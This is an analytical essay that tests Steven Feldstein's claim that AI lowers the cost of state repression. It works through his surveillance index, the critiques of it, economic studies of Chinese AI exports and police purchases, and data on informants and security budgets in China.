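# Feldstein's "Road to Digital Unfreedom": does AI lower the cost of repression?

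## What did Feldstein argue about AI and repression?

The American political scientist Steven Feldstein published the essay *The Road to Digital Unfreedom* in the *Journal of Democracy* in January 2019. He argued that artificial intelligence strengthens repressive governments against their own citizens, and that China is spreading the technology to other authoritarian and illiberal states. Feldstein was then an associate professor at Boise State University and a nonresident fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. From 2014 to 2017 he had been a deputy assistant secretary in the US State Department's human rights bureau.

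Feldstein returned to the argument in April 2019 with a longer academic paper and a short article for general readers. In September, Carnegie published his working paper with the AI Global Surveillance (AIGS) Index, which shows which of 176 countries use AI surveillance, what kinds they use and who supplies them. In AI surveillance, software rather than a person recognises faces, objects, behaviour or text. For example, a camera that feeds a guard's screen becomes AI surveillance once software compares the faces in its footage with a police database.

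### Three cases from 2018

Carnegie posted the opening of the January essay under the title *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019). Feldstein begins with Malaysia, where the Auxiliary Force, a branch of the police cooperative, had announced a partnership with the Chinese company Yitu Technology to equip its officers with facial recognition. He quotes the force's head on a plan for "real-time facial recognition and instant alerts" about people on watch lists.

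The officers' actual equipment was much more modest. The Auxiliary Force is a private company that supplies personnel to approved businesses, as the technology site Lowyat reported in *Malaysian Auxiliary Police Adopts Facial Recognition Body Cameras*. Azmi (2018), in *Face forward*, counted 67 body cameras, all offline, so officers had to download the footage at the station before the software could search it. The system cost around RM250,000 (roughly US$65,000), and the dealer or vendor paid most of it. It looks more like a sales demonstration than a new instrument of state control, though Feldstein correctly described the real-time version as a plan.

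Feldstein's next example is Singapore, where he describes a pilot project whose end goal was facial recognition on every public lamppost, officially for "crowd analytics" and counterterrorism. GovTech, the government agency in charge, described the project more cautiously. It said it was testing several kinds of sensors, including cameras that could support facial recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Singapore to pilot smart city facial recognition project*. The government gave up on a large-scale lamppost roll-out but kept its interest in sensors. In *Update on Lamppost as a Platform Project*, Josephine Teo (2023), the minister responsible, told parliament that the roll-out was not practical because mobile sensors had become cheaper and more flexible than fixed ones.

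Zimbabwe fits the thesis best. In April 2018, the Chinese start-up CloudWalk Technology reportedly agreed to supply facial recognition to the state security services and build a national image database. Feldstein notes that CloudWalk also supplied police in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other minorities. He adds that Zimbabwe's authorities had just carried out a violent crackdown after an election.

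Later research suggests that the deal led to the delivery of equipment. Travers (2024), in *Algorithmic Coloniality*, cites a former presidential adviser who confirmed that CloudWalk's sensors had arrived, and a Zimbabwean journalist who reported that the government was collecting facial data at airports, state facilities and border posts. Hikvision and Huawei, two much larger Chinese suppliers, were also involved. But the government has disclosed very little. Zheng (2026), in *Capturing the Face*, traces the best-known detail, the transfer of Zimbabweans' facial data to CloudWalk, to a newspaper interview with a company director. The interview now survives only in a web archive.

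Feldstein wrote that these were "not isolated examples". That may be true, but two of the three were trials or small pilots at the time, and the difference between announcing a system and having one that works matters for everything that follows.

### The argument, step by step

The January essay starts from three technical developments: more data from public and private sources, better machine learning, and faster processors. (Machine learning is a statistical method in which a computer derives a rule from data and applies it to new cases.) Together they let security services use material that previously went unread or unwatched, such as live video and social media posts. Feldstein calls the result a "game-changer" for authoritarian rulers. He singles out AI from other technologies, such as hacking tools and biometrics, because it ties them together and makes each more useful. In *How artificial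 intelligence systems could threaten democracy* (2019), an article for general readers, he writes that software helps security forces go through posts, text messages, emails and phone calls faster to find people who might threaten the regime.

Feldstein's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (April 2019) shows most clearly why this should matter politically. In the abstract, he lists three advantages of AI for autocrats: it helps solve problems of loyalty, it costs much less than traditional surveillance, and it works particularly well against challenges from outside the regime. He explains the first two in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (September 2019).

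Feldstein argues that AI lowers the cost of repression by saving labour, since software takes over tracking and monitoring that human operators used to do. In support, he quotes Frank La Rue, a former UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, who wrote that falling prices for technology and data storage had removed the financial and practical limits on state surveillance. But La Rue was writing in 2013, before most of the AI systems that Feldstein discusses, and he was describing the cost of collecting and storing data, whereas AI is supposed to reduce the cost of having people review it.

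Relying on fewer operators also means that fewer people can disobey the ruler or turn against him. Political scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which those who act for a ruler, such as soldiers or police, may follow their own interests instead. Suppose a president orders a colonel to clear protesters from a square. The colonel may have relatives in the crowd. He may suspect that the president will be gone in a week and not want to be responsible for bloodshed. Or he may see a chance to take power himself, because he commands the only armed men in the capital. The president needs him but cannot be sure of his intentions. If software helps a small unit find and arrest the organisers beforehand, the president may never have to give the order. Feldstein is mainly concerned with the risk of a coup, where the forces working for the regime "decide to seize power for themselves".

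In the third advantage, the April abstract uses "external" to mean people outside the ruling circle, not foreign powers. Feldstein said in a 2023 interview with J.J. Gould that until the late 1980s, autocrats most often lost power in coups by rivals inside the regime. After the Cold War, he said, the danger shifted towards mass revolts and lost elections. A ruler who fears the public more than his generals has to keep track of millions of people, a task well suited to software.

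This is in some tension with the loyalty argument. If coups matter less than they did, protection against officers who might stage one matters less too. The two arguments are more consistent if the loyalty problem is mainly that officers may refuse to fire on a crowd, because that problem is most acute when the public rises up.

Automation also lets a state watch more people. Human agents have what Feldstein calls "limited reserves of time and attention", whereas software can monitor everyone's messages and movements day and night. This wider surveillance net, as he calls it, leads to the last step, the chilling effect, in which people restrain what they say or do because someone might be watching. They cannot tell whether a program is reading their posts or tracking their phones, so they behave as if it were, and the state gets obedience without violence.

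This last step, the chilling effect, depends on people believing that the system works, whether or not it does. A government could get some of the effect from unconnected cameras. A secret system that worked perfectly would have no chilling effect until arrests began. Feldstein presents the effect as a consequence of the technology but doesn't measure it.

Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright soon made much the same case in Foreign Affairs (2020). They argued that digital tools let authoritarian regimes monitor more people with far fewer resources, and that citizens then change their behaviour without physical repression. They added that "no one has to pay a software program" to monitor messages. Software does not earn wages, but the remark is misleading about budgets, because somebody has to pay for the software, the computers and the people who maintain them.

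### A worked example

Some invented figures show how much turns on this. A city has 10,000 camera feeds, and one person can watch 20 of them at once. That takes 500 people at any moment, and with three shifts a day the city needs 1,500 watchers. Now the city installs software that scans every feed and passes 1 percent of the footage to people. The human workload drops to the equivalent of 100 feeds, which five people per shift can handle at the old ratio, or 15 people in all. (The old ratio may be too generous, since a flagged clip deserves more attention than a wall of quiet screens. With one person for each of the 100 feeds, the city would need 300 people across the three shifts. Most of the jobs still disappear.)

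Let a watcher cost $10,000 a year, and let software and computing cost $200 per feed. Cameras and cables stay out of the sum.

| | Feeds | Watchers | Cost per feed | Total cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 10,000 | 1,500 | $1,500 | $15 million |
| With software | 10,000 | 15 | $215 | $2.15 million |
| With software, larger network | 100,000 | 150 | $215 | $21.5 million |

In the last row, the government likes the results and extends the network tenfold. Watching one feed still costs 86 percent less than it did with human watchers, but total spending on surveillance is 43 percent higher. Whether AI appears to have made surveillance cheaper or more expensive therefore depends on whether one looks at the cost per feed or the total budget.

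Both would be right about their own number. Without software, the larger network would have needed 15,000 watchers and $150 million a year, and the city would probably never have built it. The argument about cost also leads to the argument about a wider net, because a government can keep the money it saves or spend it on watching more people.

The example leaves out mistakes and the police who have to act on each alert. Some of the people in the flagged footage will be innocent (false positives), and some real threats will be in the 99 percent of footage that nobody sees (false negatives). When the base rate (the share of the population who are threats) is very low, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms.

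### AI among the tools of digital repression

Feldstein treats AI surveillance as one part of digital repression, the use of information technology to watch, intimidate, coerce or harass people in order to deter challenges to the state. He sorts digital repression into six techniques in an appendix to the September paper.

| Technique | Some of his examples |
|---|---|
| Surveillance | Facial recognition, phone tapping, spyware, data-retention laws |
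| Censorship | Blocked websites, removal of content, laws against blasphemy or "false news" |
| Disinformation | False stories in pro-government outlets, bots and trolls |
| Cyber attacks and hacking | Phishing, attacks that knock websites offline |
| Internet shutdowns | Total blackouts, deliberate slowdowns |
| Targeted arrests and violence | Jailing or attacking people for what they post |

In the April abstract, Feldstein ties AI to the first four of these. Shutdowns and arrests hardly need AI, because a government can order a telecom company to cut the network and send officers to arrest people. Much of the surveillance row is also older than modern AI. A wiretap with a human listener is digital repression but not AI surveillance, and it is easy to mistakenly credit AI with the effects of the whole table. Feldstein (2021) developed this framework in his book *The Rise of Digital Repression*.

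The September paper covers three kinds of AI surveillance system. A safe city links cameras and other sensors across a city to a police command centre. Huawei says it installed 1,800 high-definition cameras in Nairobi and a command centre that supports more than 9,000 officers. Facial recognition matches faces in live or stored images against a database, and often forms part of a safe city. Smart policing software combines police and other data to find suspects or predict crime. Feldstein's starkest example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which draws on cameras, checkpoints, wireless networks, and health and bank records. The platform flags people, and security forces then detain them for questioning.

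### How far he qualified the claim

Feldstein sounded more alarmed in the January essay than in his other 2019 texts. By September he was calling the technology "value neutral," meaning that the tools do not foment repression by themselves and that a government that owns them is not necessarily abusing them. He wrote that the quality of governance matters most. He suggested asking whether a state already has a pattern of human rights violations, and whether it has a tradition of the rule of law and independent institutions that can hold officials to account.

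Feldstein criticized democracies too. In the article for general readers, he recalled that American agencies, including the FBI and the CIA, had monitored and harassed civil rights protesters and political activists, as revelations in the 1970s showed. He also wrote that there was no evidence of any other government matching China's level of AI surveillance in Xinjiang.

Feldstein's phrase "value neutral" is in slight tension with another sentence on the same page of the September paper, which says AI surveillance makes it "likelier" that democratic and authoritarian governments will breach human rights standards. The two are compatible if "neutral" describes the purpose of the tools and not the effects of making them available. When surveillance becomes easier, governments that few courts or journalists can restrain will probably do more of it. On that reading, the quality of governance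 determines which states abuse the technology, and AI increases the amount of abuse a badly governed state can carry out.

### Three separate claims

Feldstein's case combines three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

Feldstein's simplest claim is that AI surveillance is spreading. Counting the countries that use it can test this, provided that the count separates working systems from those that have only been announced.

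Another claim is that China drives the technology's spread. This is true only if Chinese companies' sales, or the loans behind them, supplied the technology to governments that could not or would not have bought it elsewhere. A large volume of sales alone would not show this. China's motive is a separate question, and Feldstein's view of it changed. In January, Feldstein described the exports as a key part of Chinese geopolitical strategy, but by late April thought that China's primary motive, for the time being, appeared to be market share and profit.

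Feldstein's most important claim for people living under these governments is that AI makes repression cheaper and more effective. It is also the hardest to test. Useful evidence would cover what governments spend, how many police they still employ, and whether protests become rarer or smaller where they adopt the software, whereas the number of cameras in a city is almost no help.

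## How widely has AI surveillance spread, and is China exporting it to autocracies?

At least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019, according to the index Feldstein published that September. He counted a country if he found credible documents pointing to such a system. The total doesn't show how many cameras a country had, how well the software worked or what the police did with it.

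### How Feldstein built the index

Feldstein had one full-time researcher and some volunteers, who went through open sources country by country, in English and other languages. These included news reports, company documents, academic articles and reports by campaign groups. Most date from 2017 to 2019, and a few go back to 2012. The team sorted the sources into three tiers of reliability, with international titles such as the New York Times and the Economist at the top, major national media next, and blogs and other web articles at the bottom. They used sources from the bottom tier only when several other sources backed them up.

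Feldstein then marked each country yes or no for safe cities, facial recognition and smart policing. He did not score the extent of surveillance, because so little is known that a score would mostly reflect the researcher's own bias. He also did not try to separate lawful policing from abuse. China and France therefore both get a yes in all three categories, although France's entry is based on projects such as a camera network in Marseille and a showcase system that Huawei gave to the town of Valenciennes.

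Feldstein found hints of AI surveillance in eight countries, including Azerbaijan, Belarus, Hungary and Turkmenistan, but not enough evidence to include them. He also warned that governments hide what they have, and that it was hard to tell whether some of the AI was "more speculative than real".

### What he found in 2019

Facial recognition was the most common type of AI surveillance, found in 64 countries. Safe city systems were in 56 countries and smart policing in 52 or 53 (the paper gives both numbers). Technology from Chinese companies was present in 63 countries and technology from US companies in 32. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries. The largest supplier from outside China, the Japanese company NEC, supplied 14.

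The finding about democracies differs most from the January essay. Fifty-one percent of liberal democracies used AI surveillance, compared with 37 percent of closed autocracies and 41 percent of each of the two groups in between. The gap between liberal democracies and closed autocracies is fragile because the country table lists 20 of the former and only 10 of the latter. Adding four more closed autocracies to the table would have erased the gap, and outsiders are most likely to miss AI surveillance in those countries.

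The results also depend on how Feldstein classified governments. He averaged three democracy ratings and divided the scale into four categories, according to Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page. This method classifies Singapore, where one party has governed since independence, as an electoral democracy.

Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of which countries adopt AI surveillance. Military spending was a better predictor, with 40 of the 50 biggest military spenders using the technology. This is probably partly because countries with large military budgets also tend to have bigger economies and more technical capacity.

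### From 18 countries to 47?

Feldstein's main evidence for rapid growth is a comparison with an earlier count by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and internet freedom. Freedom House's 2018 report found that 18 of 65 countries were using AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies. A year later, Feldstein found that 47 of the same 65 were using it.

This is weak evidence because the two counts measured different things. Freedom House counted countries that had bought monitoring technology or facial recognition from Chinese companies since January 2017, according to the Internet Society's *Internet Freedom Declines Again, with ‘Polarized Echo Chambers’ Aiding Censorship Efforts* (2018). Feldstein counted any country with a documented system, regardless of when the government bought it, and he included safe cities. Huawei's camera network in Nairobi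 was already working when the Pope visited in 2015, so it would qualify for Feldstein's list but is too old for Freedom House's count.

Feldstein wrote that it is "nearly impossible" to pin down by year which systems are in use, so his index can't show what changed in twelve months. Some of the 29 additional countries probably bought Chinese systems during that time, but these figures don't show how many.

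### The IPVM critique

The most detailed criticism came from IPVM, a research outlet that covers the video-surveillance industry. Its *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper* found both overstatements and understatements.

Some of what Feldstein classed as AI surveillance was ordinary surveillance. He used three case studies about the Swedish camera maker Axis, from China and South Korea in 2009 and Argentina in 2013, and all three described basic cameras with no AI. One source for Canada was about shopping malls testing facial recognition, not government use.

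IPVM thought Feldstein had badly understated how widely AI cameras were available. Hikvision, the Chinese camera maker, had made AI standard in its range and sold it in virtually every country. A US online shop stocked the same facial recognition camera that Hikvision had deployed in Xinjiang. In IPVM's view, Huawei came first in Feldstein's ranking largely because it publishes more about its city projects than its competitors do.

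The lists of "key companies" were the least accurate. For China, Feldstein named Axis, which had a negligible presence there, and left out Megvii, a facial recognition company that did 95 percent of its business in the country. For the United States, he left out BriefCam, which IPVM described as by far the most common AI service among American police departments.

Feldstein accepted the points about Axis and the malls and corrected his database, although the paper's country table still names Axis in all three countries. He defended his focus on large-scale government use, replying that a few cameras in one police department mean little, whereas a thousand facial recognition cameras linked to an operations centre are "a much different story". That is a reasonable answer on Hikvision, but his index doesn't make this distinction and records both cases as a yes.

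The index's count of 75 countries is more reliable than its data on suppliers. The Axis errors affect any claim about which companies dominate the market, but they don't change the total, because Argentina, China and South Korea all had suppliers besides Axis.

### Where the count stands now

The most recent edition of Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index*, from March 2022, found AI or "big data" surveillance in 97 of 179 countries.

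| | 2019 (of 176 countries) | 2022 (of 179 countries) |
|---|---|---|
| Any AI surveillance | 75 | 97 |
| Safe cities | 56 | 64 |
| Facial recognition | 64 | 78 |
| Smart policing | 52 | 69 |
| Social media surveillance | not a category | 38 |

The overall rise of 22 countries partly reflects a wider definition, since Feldstein added social media surveillance as a category. The rows that appear in both years are a better guide, and they all rose, with safe cities rising least. Some of the increase in these rows may still come from two more years of searching rather than new purchases, since the 2022 sources again go back as far as 2012.

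Of the 97 countries with AI surveillance in Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), 52 were still liberal or electoral democracies. He was most worried about "swing states", his term for weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. He put 67 countries in this group, partly on his own judgement, and 44 of them had AI surveillance. In India, for example, the authorities were using facial recognition to track down protesters.

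Some of these systems hardly worked. Feldstein reported that a smart city project in Kenya had "barely gotten off the ground" in thirteen years, and that people he spoke to in the Philippines described their government's Chinese equipment as largely "security theater".

These figures are more than four years old. The number of countries is unlikely to have fallen since, but nobody has published a comparable count. Carnegie's page for the index still shows the 2019 version.

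### Is China behind it?

Feldstein softened his view of China's AI surveillance exports during 2019. In January, he claimed they were a key part of Chinese strategy, and the abstract of his April paper called them "an important component" of it. By September, he saw only "some truth" in the idea that Chinese companies and the Chinese state were jointly exporting authoritarian technology to like-minded governments.

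Feldstein still accepted that some Chinese exports went to serious human rights violators, such as Zimbabwe and Venezuela, which could not otherwise have obtained the technology. Subsidised Chinese loans also helped countries like Kenya, Laos, Mongolia, Uganda and Uzbekistan buy systems they might not otherwise have been able to afford. In Mauritius, the Chinese government provided long-term financing on condition that the country hired Chinese firms, and Huawei then built the safe city. In these cases, China did more than win contracts that competitors would otherwise have taken.

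But Feldstein found that China was selling to liberal democracies as much as to authoritarian countries, and that companies from democracies were selling to repressive governments. Repressive countries rarely relied on a single supplier. Saudi Arabia, for example, bought safe city systems from Huawei, facial recognition cameras from NEC and mass surveillance systems from the British arms manufacturer BAE.

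His figures on the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of overseas infrastructure investment, are less telling than he suggests. He sees "considerable overlap", because 36 of the 86 participating countries have AI surveillance. That is 42 percent, almost the same as the 43 percent for all countries in the index. (In his summary, 36 is the number of participants with *Chinese* surveillance technology. On that reading the initiative does seem to matter, because the share among the other countries is only around 30 percent.)

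In the most troubling case, Wall Street Journal reporters found that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by intercepting their encrypted messages and using phone data to track their movements. Huawei employees also encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the company's video surveillance system there. Uganda later bought a similar system with facial recognition for $126 million.

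This is strong evidence that a Chinese company's staff took part in repression, but weaker evidence about AI, since intercepting messages and locating phones do not require AI. It also does not establish that the technicians were acting for Beijing.

The interviews Feldstein cites from Thailand suggest that China was not pushing AI on the country. An interior ministry official said that China had not offered any AI and that "Thais have to ask". Other interviewees stressed that Thailand balances between foreign powers and avoids depending on any one of them. Somkiat Tangkitvanich, a Thai technology expert, called the smart city "a joke" and said a minister had boasted to him about one in Phuket that turned out to be free Wi-Fi for tourists. These few interviews can't rule out a Chinese strategy elsewhere, but they show that the Thai government was choosing what to buy.

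Commercial and state motives are hard to tell apart because Huawei itself is hard to separate from the Chinese state. It reportedly receives large subsidies, and its founder is a former army officer. Huawei says it would refuse a government demand for user data, but a 2015 Chinese law requires companies to hand over source code or encryption keys on request. Even so, a company with close ties to the state can sell cameras simply because they are profitable. The motive may make little difference to the people under surveillance, but it matters for predicting which governments will get the cameras. A company seeking profit will sell to any government that pays, whereas a state seeking influence may subsidise the governments it hopes to win over.

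### The trade study

A country-by-country index cannot show whether China favours autocratic customers. For that, one needs data on individual sales, which is what Beraja, Kao and colleagues, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, set out to collect. The four economists started from the 1,300 sources behind Feldstein's index and confirmed that 313 of them referred to actual trade deals. (The other 987 are not necessarily wrong. A report about police using facial recognition can support an entry in the index without mentioning a sale.)

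They then searched company websites and news reports for every firm in the index, and did the same for 2,878 surveillance AI companies from a financial database. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with buyers in 136 countries. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, only about 15 percent of the total, and the United States came second with 215. The totals include sales to private companies, some of which were government subcontractors.

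The main finding is that autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import surveillance AI, and to import it from China. But among the 100 largest economies, they import much less of it on average than other countries do.

| Average number of deals per importing country | Strong democracies (48) | Weak democracies and autocracies (52) |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
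| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

"More likely" is relative to other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics. Autocracies and weak democracies tend to be poorer and to import less of every advanced technology. After adjusting for income and distance, Beraja and colleagues found that a typical exporter was 3.8 percentage points less likely to sell other advanced technology to them than to a mature democracy. For surveillance AI, the gap was only about half a point. These governments buy more surveillance AI than their other advanced imports would suggest, but the typical buyer is still a rich democracy.

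China's sales are more clearly skewed toward autocracies and weak democracies. It was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to these governments than to mature democracies, again after adjusting for income and distance, though the data are compatible with anything from about 2 to 42 points. It was about equally likely to sell other advanced technologies to either group. The economists detected no skew in US surveillance AI exports. American companies might not disclose sales to dictators, but China still stood out when compared with the rest of the world excluding the United States.

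This is compatible with Feldstein's remark that China sells to democracies as much as to authoritarian markets, because the number of Chinese deals was split almost evenly between the two groups. The tilt toward autocracies appears once we account for how much richer democracies are and how much more they buy from other suppliers.

The study gives less support to the idea that Chinese money drives the sales. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to import Chinese surveillance AI, and the result was similar for separate categories of aid and finance. Loans may still have been decisive in some places, such as Mauritius, but they don't explain the overall pattern.

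### Unrest and declining institutions

Autocracies and weak democracies imported more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest was one standard deviation higher than usual, the chance of a Chinese deal that year was 7 to 10 percentage points higher. Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in the years before or after, in mature democracies, or in imports of American surveillance AI. They suggest that Chinese products suit these buyers because police in China wanted them for the same purpose.

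The finding fits the thesis well, with two reservations. The measure of unrest, which comes from an automated database of news reports, is very broad and includes "demands" and "disapproval" as well as protests and violence. Because the data are yearly, we also can't tell whether a government signed the contract before or after the protests.

Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline between 2005–2007 and the end of the 2010s. The imports may not have caused the decline. A ruler who feels threatened may buy cameras, harass the opposition and pressure the media all at once, and elections would then get worse even if the cameras never worked. The study contains some evidence for this explanation. Imports of Chinese weapons also rose in years of unrest, and election quality also fell where governments bought American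 surveillance AI, although that estimate is less certain. The economists say that the imports and the decline may be "joint outcomes" of a move towards greater political control.

They also found that only 1 of 21 heavy importers went on to become a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. The difference is suggestive, but it amounts to only four countries, and the same objection applies.

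Beraja and colleagues released the first version of the study in 2023. In May 2026, Kao's website still listed it as a working paper, which the American Economic Review had invited them to revise and resubmit.

### Six systems in six countries

If so many of the buyers are democracies, it matters whether their systems differ from those in autocracies. In *From Democracies to Autocracies* (June 2026), Sania, Ziosi and Barez compared six AI systems through ten stages, from the original idea to current use. They found features that enable authoritarian practices in democracies and autocracies alike, in different combinations. They had expected these features to vary significantly with the type of regime.

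Some governments reuse civilian data for policing. Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial recognition system, as a convenient way to pay for the metro. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 residents over protests, and some past protesters reported being arrested ahead of public holidays, before anyone had demonstrated. In Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform draws on databases of second-hand cars.

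Another is a safeguard that has little effect in practice. Flock Safety, a private American company, has licence plate cameras in more than 6,000 US cities. Police officers must record a reason for each search, but they often write something so vague that an audit is useless. The Israeli military said its analysts checked every target its Lavender system proposed in Gaza, but investigative reporters found that the analysts spent about 20 seconds on each, confirming only that the target was male.

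The other two systems were British police vans with live facial recognition, whose operators have wide discretion, and SlimmeCheck, which Amsterdam built to detect welfare fraud. In tests, SlimmeCheck was more likely to wrongly flag applicants who were not Dutch citizens.

These findings don't mean that the six systems are equally dangerous. Sania and colleagues chose systems with enough public documentation and looked only for features that enable abuse, leaving those that restrain it for later work. One would expect democracies to differ from autocracies in such restraints, which include courts, audits and a free press. What has happened to the six systems is only weak evidence of this. Amsterdam's officials dropped SlimmeCheck after a series of bias audits, the only confirmed shutdown by a government among the six, but the American and British systems are still expanding, as are the Russian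 and Chinese ones.

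## Does AI make repression cheaper and more effective?

The most direct test comes from China, where a government database lists what local police forces buy. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), by the same four economists who studied the export trade, uses it to examine whether facial recognition reduces unrest.

### Protest, weather and facial recognition

The economists used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They then searched almost 3 million government contracts for purchases by police and other security agencies from facial recognition companies. In one contract, a city police force in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

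Unrest led security agencies to buy more AI. When a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) had one standard deviation more unrest than usual, its agencies' AI purchases were about 0.2 standard deviations higher in the next quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. AI purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the agencies were mostly reacting to it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most AI may also have the most protests, even if the AI prevents some. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely but doesn't depend on the police. A storm can keep people at home, or cause damage that brings them out to complain. The researchers used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest,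 taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.

The economists could then check whether the same protest-friendly weather produced less unrest where the police had already accumulated more AI. Leaving out the terms for fixed differences between places and periods, their basic estimate is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.23 × (weather × AI) − 0.008 × AI

Variables are measured in standard deviations from the average. In a prefecture with an average stock of AI, one more unit of protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.92 units. With one more unit of AI, the same weather raises unrest by 0.69, about a quarter less. With one more unit of a combined measure of AI and cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not clearly suppress unrest, which is some evidence against the idea that seeing a camera is enough to deter people.

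Unlike the weather, the amount of AI that police buy is a choice, so other differences between cities could explain the result. A well-run city, for example, might buy a lot of technology and also be good at settling grievances. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the test with AI bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and public banks, and found no detectable effect on unrest. Accounting for past police hiring also hardly changed the main result. These checks are reassuring but not decisive, because the estimates for police AI and other AI are so imprecise that the difference between them could be chance. The main estimate is also uncertain. With all the controls included, the data are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from 2 to 54 percent.

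According to the last term in the equation, prefectures with more AI had almost the same amount of unrest in average weather as before they acquired it. This comparison is less reliable than the weather test, for the reason already given, but it means the study is evidence that AI reduces flare-ups, not that it lowers the everyday level of protest.

Beraja told MIT News, in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, that the technology is "effective in chilling unrest". That may be true, but the study can't distinguish a chilling effect from the effect of arrests. People may have stayed at home because they feared the cameras, or the police may have used the cameras to find and arrest organisers beforehand.

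### Police jobs and AI companies

Police hiring was significantly lower a year after a department bought AI, and more of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrols. Beraja and colleagues suggest that software can replace some patrol officers, but that people still have to analyse its output. The hiring data are much better evidence for Feldstein's argument that AI saves labour than the 2013 remark about storage prices that he relied on in 2019.

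But the study does not show that total spending fell, since a police department can hire fewer officers and still spend more. It counts only new recruits, not the whole force, and does not add up wages, software bills and maintenance.

Two years after winning a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Around half of the extra products were for commercial customers. These companies were also 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies whose first contract came from another public body in similar conditions. The difference is large, since only about 1 percent of the companies with such security contracts exported at all.

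Unrest in China leads to police contracts, and the contracts help create better products, some of which are exported. If those products also get cheaper, repression will lower the cost of later repression. Beraja and colleagues attribute only "a component" of the state's coercive capacity to AI and say they don't regard it as the main source of China's political stability so far.

### The people behind the cameras

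The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks the attention to facial recognition has obscured how much of the work of surveillance in China people still do. He based his book *The Sentinel State* (2024) largely on yearbooks that Chinese local governments publish about their own achievements. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he calls labour and organisation the backbone of the system and estimates that between 9.8 and 15.4 million people serve as general informants, mostly without pay. That estimate excludes specialised informants who work for the police.

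On politically sensitive dates, the Chinese authorities may assign five people to watch a single target. They also use "grid management", which divides neighbourhoods into grids of about 1,000 residents, as Pei explained to Cheung (2024) in *Minxin Pei on China’s Surveillance State*. An attendant patrols each grid and reports problems through a phone app. At that ratio, covering all of China would take about 1.4 million attendants.

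These numbers are large, but so is China's population, and East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, is a useful comparison. Pei estimates in The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024) that China's domestic security agency has about 100,000 agents. CNAS's *The Digital Dictators* (2020) gives the range for East German informants.

| | East Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Secret police | 91,000 | About 100,000 |
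| Share of population | 0.6% | 0.007% |
| Informants | 500,000 to 2 million | 9.8 to 15.4 million |
| Share of population | 3 to 12.5% | 0.7 to 1.1% |

The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure for secret police leaves out the Ministry of State Security, and an informant in one country may do far more than an informant in the other. Pei told Cheung that only about 3 percent of the information from China's general informants concerns political enemies. Still, China seems to need far fewer watchers per inhabitant than East Germany did.

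Technology probably accounts for part of this. Pei notes that the police in Shanghai can locate a traveller from Beijing as soon as he turns on his phone, which the Stasi could not do. But he also points out that the Communist Party spreads surveillance work across universities, state companies and neighbourhood committees, so the people doing it don't appear on the secret police payroll.

### What happened to security budgets

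China's official domestic security budget more than doubled between 2012 and 2022, from 711 billion to 1.44 trillion yuan. It covers courts and prosecutors as well as police, but leaves out the Ministry of State Security. Its share of total government spending barely changed, going from 5.6 percent to 5.5 percent. AI has therefore not produced a visible saving, although nobody knows what the budget would have been without it.

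Local governments bear most of the cost, and the national total doesn't show the large differences between them. ChinaFile's *Budgeting for Surveillance* compared surveillance purchases with the published budgets of seven cities and found that the purchases took up a much bigger share of the budget in some places than in others.

The sharpest increase was in Xinjiang, the region with the most intrusive AI surveillance. Domestic security spending there rose from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017, according to Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Domestic Security Spending* (2018). Ten years earlier it had been 5.45 billion. The region's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, was recruiting police and building police stations on an unprecedented scale.

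Zenz and Leibold (2019), in *Securitizing Xinjiang*, studied official job advertisements and found that most of the recruitment was for assistant police, who have fewer powers than regular officers. Under an earlier scheme, one officer led up to three assistants in each village (Jamestown Foundation, *Xinjiang's Rapidly Evolving Security State*). Assistants had traditionally earned little, but Xinjiang now offered them high salaries and required little education. Many applicants came from ethnic minorities, including Uyghurs who would police other Uyghurs.

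Zenz and Leibold see the jobs as a way of keeping order. A government that hires people partly to keep them loyal has no reason to replace them with software, however cheap it gets. This is almost the opposite of the pattern in *AI-tocracy*, where police forces hired fewer people and wanted them to be more skilled. Xinjiang is probably too unusual to refute that pattern. It also has less weight in *AI-tocracy* than one might expect, because the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by provincial governments, and Xinjiang's regional government signed almost 40 percent of the region's police AI contracts.

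### Do the two sets of findings conflict?

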